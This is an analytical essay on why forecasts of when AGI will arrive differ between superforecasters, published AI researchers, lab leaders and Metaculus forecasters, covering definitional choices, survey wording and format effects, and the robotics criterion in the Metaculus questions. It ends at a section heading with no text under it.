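# How AGI definitions and question wording affect the gap between superforecasters' and AI insiders' timelines

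## The gap in AGI dates and the parts of an AGI definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, but there is no agreed threshold. Some definitions also include physical work, some include a condition on price, and some count a system only once it has changed the economy. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and reports have usually ranked the groups of forecasters in the same order. Leaders of AI companies expect it within a few years, published AI researchers expect it later, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-run predictions, have tended to expect it later still.

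That ordering often rests on answers to different questions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the average expert in a survey. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The experts had estimated what share of their own panel would, in December 2030, pick a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to the world. Their average answer was 23 percent, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the post in which the Forecasting Research Institute presented the survey and drew much the same contrast. Amodei's answer is a date and the experts' is a share of a panel, so the difference between them can't be measured in years.

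### Who the forecasters are

Superforecasters earned the name in tournaments such as the Good Judgment Project, where the questions were mostly political and economic and resolved soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has 60 of them on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which forecasts AI progress month by month. Their tournament record is evidence of skill, but on a different kind of question from when AGI will arrive. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. Language models drafted most of the report, and staff checked it.

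"Experts" in this literature are usually published researchers, and few of them work at the companies building the most advanced models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the third in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It therefore excluded people who don't publish, such as many engineers at companies like OpenAI. The fourth survey, fielded in December 2024, has the same limitation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey drew its names.

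LEAP surveys a broader group of experts but still includes few insiders. At its launch, its 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. Only 20 of the industry group, about 6 percent of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute compared the expert groups pair by pair and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not far from what chance would produce. It took this as a reason to doubt that employees of AI companies are unusually optimistic. The inference is weak for frontier labs in particular, since roughly three quarters of the industry group worked elsewhere.

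The views of lab insiders, meaning the leaders and employees of companies that build frontier models, are therefore known mainly from their chief executives' public statements. Insiders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have a financial stake in the answer. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about timing, so the investment is not independent evidence for the claims.

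AI-focused forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project and the forecasting team Samotsvety, are a fourth group that often gets counted under one of the others. They specialise in AI but are neither lab staff nor typical superforecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a related population, roughly "junior AI professionals", half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. HLMI is the AI Impacts term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Published researchers put it at 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The definitions are close, so wording can't explain most of the twelve-year difference. Who chose to take part may matter a good deal.

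The AI Futures Project forecasts the date of a different event, an intelligence explosion, which is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references the group's November 2026 update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion could begin well before machines can do every job.

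The table lists some of the dates that people compare and the event each one refers to. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Asked or stated | Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Most of the LEAP panel agrees that a commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute |
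| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | The same | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Portfolio |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 | Every occupation can be automated | Portfolio |
| AI-focused forecasters | About 2025 | 2030, for half of them | Close to the "every task" definition | Epoch AI |
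| Chief executive of Anthropic | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | *Introducing LEAP* |
| Chief executive of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Five to ten years away | AI with all the cognitive capabilities humans have | *Introducing LEAP* |

On the one question that both superforecasters and LEAP's experts answered, the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date. The wording of a question can evidently change the date more than the choice of forecaster. In a single survey, published researchers gave dates 56 years apart for "every task" and "every occupation", while only about 20 years separate Amodei from the superforecasters.

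### The choices inside a definition

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that most definitions of AGI have hidden parameters. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. To show that this matters, Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to test a strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under only one family. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure its size.

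The choice between a capability definition and a deployment definition probably has the largest consequences. A capability definition is met when a system can do certain things, whether or not anyone uses it; Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A deployment definition is met only when AI is in use or has had some effect. In the clearest example, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognise AGI only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to press reports cited in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers rejected deployment as a criterion in their "Levels of AGI" framework because legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

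Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it starts to measurably affect society. No one knows how much time will pass between these stages. Productivity gains from electrification appeared in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

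Real definitions mix the two kinds. LEAP's is mostly about capability, but it requires the system to be commercially available, so a model that a lab kept for internal use would not count. This matters for a comparison with insiders, because they would know about the internal model. Readers also confuse the two kinds. Sarma and colleagues describe the AI Impacts question on "full automation of labor" as requiring economic deployment, although its text rules adoption out. Grace and colleagues suspected that some of their respondents had made the same mistake and so had answered a different question from the one written.

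The definitions also differ on physical work. LEAP's question covers only occupations that are primarily non-physical, while HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house.

AGI definitions differ in which humans they compare the AI with. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds from "Levels of AGI": the 50th percentile of skilled adults for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso", and better than all humans for "Superhuman". LEAP uses the 90th-percentile professional as of 2025, but a footnote to the institute's summary paraphrases this as "top human performance", which is a harder test. HLMI has also had two meanings. One is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but an older survey by Müller and Bostrom set a much lower bar, machines that carry out most professions at least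 as well as a typical human.

Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said it exists. The poll is small, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also hinted in September 2026 that the company's latest model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

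The share of tasks that an AGI definition requires can change the forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90 percent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 percent of them within 50. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points therefore doubled the median forecast from 25 to 50 years. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", which means anything over half if read literally.

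AGI definitions rarely specify how often the system has to succeed, and neither HLMI nor LEAP's definition does. METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks, reports the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. In December 2025, it reported a length of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50 percent success. Four months later, the best figure for any model at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours.

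The two definitions set different cost limits. LEAP allows a system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, while HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than workers. A system that did the job at twice a worker's wage would meet LEAP's cost condition but not HLMI's.

A definition can also require one system or allow many. LEAP's definition describes a single system that covers every non-physical occupation. The AI Impacts definition of full automation is met if machines "could be built" for any given occupation, so a different specialised machine for each occupation would satisfy it.

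The last part of a definition is who decides whether AGI has arrived. In LEAP's AGI question, it has arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and how the panel will read the criteria. Answers to panel questions can also be misreported. The institute first presented the 23 percent figure for the "rapid" scenario as a probability, then corrected its report after a reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that respondents had predicted a share of votes. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99 percent sure of it. The institute's later AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will say AGI exists. Aguilera Briones also warns that a company that profits from one verdict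 makes a poor judge, however good its technical criteria.

### What a median year is

A person's median year is the year by which they give an event a 50 percent chance of happening. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never, which is different from predicting that it will happen in 2040.

Surveys also differ in how they combine individual answers into a group forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each researcher, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each set, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. With this method, a minority who put HLMI centuries away makes the group's date later, whereas the median would be the same however far away that minority put it.

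LEAP's medians are also conditional on arrival. Panelists first gave the probability that the panel would judge AGI to have arrived before 2100, and then a date assuming it would. The experts' median answers were 80 percent and 2050, which together imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80). For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional forecast is 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but it suggests that the conditional wording makes the headline date about seven years earlier.

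Lab leaders seldom give a median. Amodei has written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which is the early end of a range. Treating 2026 as his median would widen any gap with superforecasters' timelines, regardless of how each side defined AGI.

Forecasts also depend on when they were made. The published researchers' date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys fourteen months apart, so an old forecast from one group and a new one from another can differ by a decade because of timing alone.

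### Splitting a gap in two

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about timelines. They don't estimate how much, which would require four dates.

Let S(D) be the superforecasters' median year under definition D, and I(D) the insiders' median year. Call the definition that the superforecasters answered Ds, and the one that the insiders had in mind Di. The gap people quote is S(Ds) − I(Di). Adding and subtracting S(Di), the superforecasters' date for the insiders' definition, gives

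S(Ds) − I(Di) = [S(Ds) − S(Di)] + [S(Di) − I(Di)]

The first bracket is the wording component, which is how much the same people's dates differ between two definitions. The second is the remaining disagreement, which is how much the two groups' dates differ under the same definition.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Invented median years | Insiders' definition (Di) | Superforecasters' definition (Ds) |
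|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2047 |
| Insiders | 2028 | 2031 |

The quoted gap is 2047 − 2028, or 19 years. By the formula, wording accounts for 12 of them (2047 − 2035) and disagreement for 7 (2035 − 2028). But the calculation could just as well go through the insiders' answers:

S(Ds) − I(Di) = [I(Ds) − I(Di)] + [S(Ds) − I(Ds)]

Now wording accounts for 3 years (2031 − 2028) and disagreement for 16 (2047 − 2031). So with the same four dates, wording can account for either most of the gap or a small part of it.

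Both calculations are correct. The superforecasters in the example think that 12 years separate the two thresholds, and the insiders think that 3 do. This 9-year difference is a disagreement about the world, but the first formula counts it as an effect of wording, while the second counts it as disagreement. It is clearer to divide the gap into three parts: 3 years from wording, since both groups accept that the thresholds are at least that far apart, 7 years from disagreement about when the easier threshold will be reached, and 9 years from disagreement about how much longer the harder one will take.

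There are serious reasons to disagree about how long AI will take to get from meeting an easy definition of AGI to meeting a hard one. Amodei describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research build their successors. If he is right, a system that meets an easy definition could soon lead to one that meets a hard one, and the choice of definition would hardly change the forecast date. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did will expect the two to be decades apart.

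In practice, one of the four dates, I(Ds), is usually unknown. Superforecasters have answered AGI questions under several definitions, but a chief executive typically gives one date for one loosely described system. That leaves only the first formula, which will make wording look more important than insiders would consider it if they expect the shorter interval.

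## How AI researchers answer about tasks and about occupations

The clearest evidence that wording can change a forecast comes from the AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked some respondents when machines will outperform people at every task (HLMI) and others when machines will outperform people at every occupation ("full automation of labor", or FAOL). The answers have been more than fifty years apart in all four surveys, even though the two questions sound nearly interchangeable.

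### The sample and the two questions

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 of the people who had published at the six venues in 2022. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent among working addresses. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues and drew 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. According to Portfolio, the December 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, or 10 percent, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

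The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, so that people with strong views about AGI would not be much more likely than others to take part. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was that people in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey underrepresents industry researchers even among those who publish.

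The team randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. In 2023 this produced 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The numbers differ because of how the team allocated the questions rather than because people skipped one, since on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their dates has to come from the questions.

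High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) both require that unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI applies this standard to "every task", while FAOL applies it to one occupation at a time and is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable". Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and respondents are instructed to think about feasibility, not adoption.

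The questions differ in two other ways. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". And only the FAOL respondents answered about specific occupations before the question about all occupations. They gave dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for that too.

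The group forecast is the average of the curves fitted to individual answers. In 2023, the team coded answers such as "never" as 100 million years and kept them in that average. If a tenth of respondents answer "never", the other nine tenths must give an average probability of about 56 percent (0.5 / 0.9) for the group forecast to reach 50 percent.

The table gives the years in which the group forecast reached 50 percent. The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for December 2024 from Portfolio.

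| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 as the 2022 forecast for HLMI. AI Impacts first reported that figure, but small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it by a year.

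The forecast dates for the two questions are much closer at low probabilities. In 2023, the researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10 percent chance by 2037. That gap is 10 years, compared with 69 years at 50 percent.

The FAOL date has also been erratic. It moved later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years in the fourteen months to the 2023 survey. Over those fourteen months, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have steadier views about particular tasks than about the automation of everything, though most of the tasks were expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move.

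### Why the order is puzzling

Occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly after it. In terms of probabilities, for any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The researchers' answers instead imply that FAOL is less likely than HLMI by 2037. They gave FAOL a 10 percent chance by that year. A straight line between their two published points for HLMI (10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047) puts its chance by 2037 at about 30 percent.

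Respondents' answers about tasks and occupations could be consistent if an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks. Someone who does a job also decides which tasks need doing, coordinates with colleagues and is responsible for the result over months or years. A respondent who pictured "tasks" as short, well-specified assignments could reasonably expect machines to master them long before machines could do whole jobs. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. But the definition of HLMI covers "every task", and running a project for a year is a task in the ordinary sense of the word. Some respondents may have read the definition more narrowly, but little in its wording supports that reading.

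A third estimate by Grace and colleagues gives some support to the view that 2047 is what researchers really think and 2116 is a mistake. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extrapolated. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, this estimate concerns one area of AI at a time and assumes a constant rate of progress, so it is weak evidence about when the last occupation will become automatable.

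The HLMI date may also be too early. Respondents who gave dates for particular tasks gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years later than the HLMI date, even though "every task" would seem to include solving such a problem. The difference is small and the averages are noisy, but people asked about every task at once may well picture a typical task instead of the hardest one, which would make their dates too early.

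### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the difference. Their 2024 preprint lists several possible explanations. The journal version, published in October 2025, drops the suggestions that respondents forgot about physical work or thought the question included adoption. It keeps the possibility that respondents see tasks and occupations as less closely connected, and it still cites two differences in the questionnaire: the clause about scientific disruption and the preceding questions about single occupations.

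Given the published numbers, any explanation has to apply to most of the FAOL respondents. Suppose that a share q of them gave FAOL no chance before 2037 and the rest answered as the HLMI respondents did. The group's forecast for 2037 would then be (1 − q) × 30 percent, which equals the actual 10 percent only if q is two thirds. This calculation is rough because it relies on the straight line above, but a confused minority could not have produced the result.

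#### Reading "automatable" as "automated"

Respondents may have given the date when machines will have taken over every job rather than the date when they could. This mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues made it too. Both questions include the instruction to think about feasibility, so the mistake can explain the difference only if people ignore that instruction more often when they think about occupations. That is plausible, because people usually discuss the automation of jobs in terms of who will lose them, while "task" has no such association.

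The survey dates are evidence against expected adoption delays being the full reason that researchers put full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If all respondents had added the same delay for adoption, the 10 percent and 50 percent dates would have moved equally far, but the first moved by 10 years and the second by 69. Measured from 2023, FAOL is 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at 10 percent (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times as far at 50 percent (93 against 24). The researchers' answers therefore look more like the time to HLMI multiplied by a roughly constant factor than like HLMI dates with a fixed delay added. Adoption delays could still explain this pattern if the people who expect slow technical progress also expect slow adoption.

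The other evidence comes from the answers about single occupations. Grace and colleagues' chart places truck driver and retail salesperson among the near-term milestones, on a scale that runs to about the mid-2030s. Few people would expect machines to have replaced every truck driver and shop assistant by then, so respondents who gave such dates were presumably thinking about feasibility. They gave their dates for FAOL a few questions later, and there is no obvious reason why they would have switched to thinking about adoption in between.

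#### Forgetting physical work

Both definitions include physical work. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents might remember this only when they think about occupations, because jobs like plumbing or nursing remind them of physical work and the phrase "every task" may not.

Respondents' choices of the last occupation make this unlikely to be the main cause. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Healthcare involves a good deal of physical work, but construction and repair didn't make the top five. Respondents had just given a date for "AI researcher", which may have made them think of computing jobs and skewed the list somewhat.

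The dates for specific tasks support the same conclusion. Respondents expected a machine to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, which is sooner than HLMI, and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22. So if the HLMI respondents did forget about electricians, reminding them would probably not have added many years to their answers.

#### Thinking about single occupations first

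The questions asked before FAOL could have made respondents' FAOL dates later. FAOL arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable, so a person who has just written "mathematician" and "2090" can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI respondents weren't asked to name or date the hardest task.

This explanation fits the calculation above better than the others do, because everyone who answered about FAOL went through the same sequence of questions. If it is right, the earlier questions may have improved the FAOL answers by giving respondents a reason to think about the hardest case. HLMI also depends on its hardest case, but the respondents who were asked about HLMI had no such reason to consider it.

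The 2023 survey can't confirm it, since no group answered about FAOL without first answering the preceding questions. But the anonymised answers are public, so one could partly check it by comparing each respondent's date for the occupation they named with their date for FAOL. If the two are usually close, thinking about the hardest case explains most of the difference. If FAOL comes decades after an occupation that the same person thought would be among the last, there is another cause, and a good candidate is that respondents read "automatable" as "automated".

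#### The disruption clause

HLMI respondents were asked to ignore the possibility of a major disruption to science, while FAOL respondents could consider wars, pandemics and anything else that might stop progress. This must explain some of the difference, but probably not much. For it to explain all of the difference, by the same arithmetic as before, FAOL respondents would have to see a two-thirds chance that a disruption will prevent full automation by 2037 in cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then. Some people may be that pessimistic, but it would be surprising if the average researcher were.

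#### Careless answers

Some respondents were clearly careless. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of about 17,800 answers (about 3 percent) because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. Carelessness of this kind adds noise to both questions, but it would not put FAOL after HLMI in all four surveys.

Most respondents were probably making up a date on the spot. Only 7.6 percent reported having thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI will arrive, and the team estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. This explains why small differences between the questions could have such large effects, but not why occupations in particular get later dates.

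The strongest explanations are that the preceding questions influenced the answers, that respondents read the FAOL question as one about adoption, and that a job is more than its tasks. A new survey could distinguish between these by asking some people about FAOL with no examples first, and others about HLMI after they have named the hardest task and given a date for it. It could also explicitly ask a third group when machines will actually have replaced all human workers. If that group gave the same date as people asked the ordinary FAOL question, this would suggest that respondents have been reading the ordinary version as a question about adoption.

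### Asking for a year or for a probability

Another experiment in the surveys changed only the answer format and kept the definition the same. A random half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years until they thought a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept for consistency. Each person had the same format throughout.

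In 2023, the fixed-probability group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. The fixed-year group gave it the same chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight. The fixed-year format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate.

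This 17-year gap is easier to interpret than the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, because it can't come from a difference in meaning. It is also large compared with the differences between groups of researchers. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and years spent in the field had no significant effect.

The format can't explain the difference between HLMI and FAOL, since the team assigned it independently of the question and both groups contained people with each format. But it does make the FAOL date less reliable than it looks. The half of the sample given fixed years considered nothing beyond 2073, 50 years away, and the group's 50 percent date is 2116. For these respondents, the part of the curve that determines the 50 percent date is extrapolated from the gamma distribution, and a different type of curve fitted to the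 same answers could give a different year. The 10 percent dates don't have this problem. AI Impacts (2024) has published a separate report, by Tom Adamczewski, on how to analyse these forecasts.

Public statements about AGI also come in both formats. A chief executive who says that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 starts from a level of confidence and gives a year, while a forecaster who gives it a 20 percent chance by 2030 starts from the year. If other people respond to the format as these researchers did, statements that start from a year will tend to sound more sceptical even when the beliefs are the same.

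### Why the result doesn't carry over to other groups

The 69-year difference is a wording component, as defined in the earlier decomposition, but only for published researchers. Because the experiment compares answers within that one population, it doesn't show how much wording contributes to the gap between superforecasters and insiders.

Superforecasters and lab insiders may also be less sensitive to wording than researchers who are thinking about the question for the first time. Superforecasters are practiced at reading resolution criteria closely, and lab leaders talk about AGI constantly. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case among college graduates, whose estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Grace and colleagues suspect that expertise and quantitative training make people less susceptible, but they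 have no direct test of this.

Wording accounts for part of a gap only if the group with the later dates also answered the question that produces later dates. If superforecasters had answered about every task while insiders had every occupation in mind, using the same definition for both groups would widen the gap.

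## The two Metaculus AGI questions and the robotics requirement

The AI Impacts surveys define their milestones in a sentence or two. Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, has two AGI questions that instead list specific tests, including taking a school exam, playing a video game and assembling a model car. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median forecast of 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first "general" one. People often cite one of these dates as when forecasters expect AGI.

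Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, regardless of their forecasting record or knowledge of AI. Some superforecasters and lab employees probably take part, but the community median mixes their answers with everyone else's, so it doesn't represent either group. The two questions are still useful for showing the effect of wording. Each has attracted more than 1,700 forecasters, many of whom have presumably answered both, so most of the difference between the two dates should come from the criteria.

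### The criteria

Anthony (2020) opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. The easier question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, although Anthony acknowledged in the text that the criteria set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about parity between human and machine intelligence.

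| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average 90 percent across the subjects of a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
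| Game or robot | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

In a Turing test, judges talk with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judges know what they are looking for and ask hard questions. Winograd schemas are sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The question set, usually called MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Few graduates could average 90 percent on it.

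Both questions require a single "unified" system, so a company can't pass by bundling four specialised programs. The system has to be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays the game. In the version of the general question that Matuschak copied into public notes, the equivalent example is reporting progress "during model assembly".

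The general question's requirements have become slightly easier to meet since it opened. An earlier version of its text, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required at least 75 percent in every MMLU subject as well as the 90 percent average. Copies from February and March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, require only the average. Under the older version, a bad answer key in one subject could have kept a system that passed everything else from qualifying.

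The robotics criterion is also narrower than the phrase "general robotic capabilities" suggests. The robot has to work autonomously from instructions that a person could read, but it only has to succeed in one demonstration and doesn't have to wire a house or do a person's job.

### How the medians have moved

The table gives the community's median at each date for which a copy exists.

| Date of copy | Weakly general | General | Source |
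|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

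The median for the general question shifted later by more than three years during 2025 and has changed little since, although it shifted earlier by seven months in under three weeks between February and March 2026. A difference of a few months between two copies of the forecast therefore means very little.

The median date on the weakly general question has moved steadily later. It moved almost 16 months in about a year, so it was roughly two years away in both July 2025 and July 2026. It had been moving later before that as well. The median was 18 October 2025 when a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, created the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*.

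The community is also much less certain than a single date implies. In June 2026, the middle half of its probability ran from November 2026 to March 2032 for the weakly general question and from March 2029 to June 2041 for the general one. These forecasts may be out of date. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their own timelines considerably in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and Metaculus forecasters may have reacted to the same evidence.

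### How much of the interval is robotics

In July 2026 the two questions' medians were about 50 months apart. The model car requirement is the most obvious difference between the questions, but the general question also has a longer Turing test and harder exams, so the gap can't be attributed to robotics alone.

Another Metaculus forecast helps to separate them. A November 2025 copy of the page for Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) lists a question about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, with a median of 10 May 2029. At the end of October, the medians for the weakly general and general systems were October 2027 and June 2033, so the median for the long Turing test was 19 months later than the first and 49 months earlier than the second.

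If Metaculus removed the robotics requirement, a system would still have to pass the long Turing test, so the general date could move earlier by about four years at most. The actual effect is probably close to that, because the exams look like a minor obstacle. In early 2025, *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of AGI forecasts from several sites, reported that GPT-4o already scored 88.7 percent on MMLU. The paper identified programming and robotics as the criteria furthest from being met, with robotics probably the last to be met because coding ability was improving so quickly.

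The robotics requirement moves the median by years, but its effect looks smaller in terms of probability. The forecasters gave the long Turing test a 75 percent chance by October 2033, and the general system a 50 percent chance by June 2033. Ignoring the difference of a few months, there is about a 25 percent chance that no AI has passed the Turing test by then, and about a 25 percent chance that one has passed but some other criterion is missing. Dropping the robotics requirement would therefore raise the chance of a general system by mid-2033 from 50 percent to at most about 75 percent.

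Both calculations treat the forecasters on the two questions as a single group. Only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for the general question, and those 175 may have been more or less optimistic than the others.

A cruder check comes from Manifold, where traders gave a 47 percent chance of AGI before 2028 and a 57 percent chance before 2029, according to *Forecasting AGI*. That puts their median in early 2028, while Metaculus's median for the general question was then around the middle of 2030. The Manifold market defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and did not require a robot. Its median was more than two years earlier even though its definition was broader on intellectual work, but Manifold's traders may just be more bullish.

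The robotics requirement's effect of two to four years is small compared with the decades between published researchers' dates for AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation. The superforecasters' date of 2047, which covers only non-physical work, is about 15 years later than the Metaculus date for a definition that includes a robot. The robotics requirement can't explain that gap, because removing it from the Metaculus question would widen the gap. The breadth of work that a definition covers probably matters far more, and the difference between the two groups of forecasters may too.

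### Criteria that can delay an answer without measuring ability

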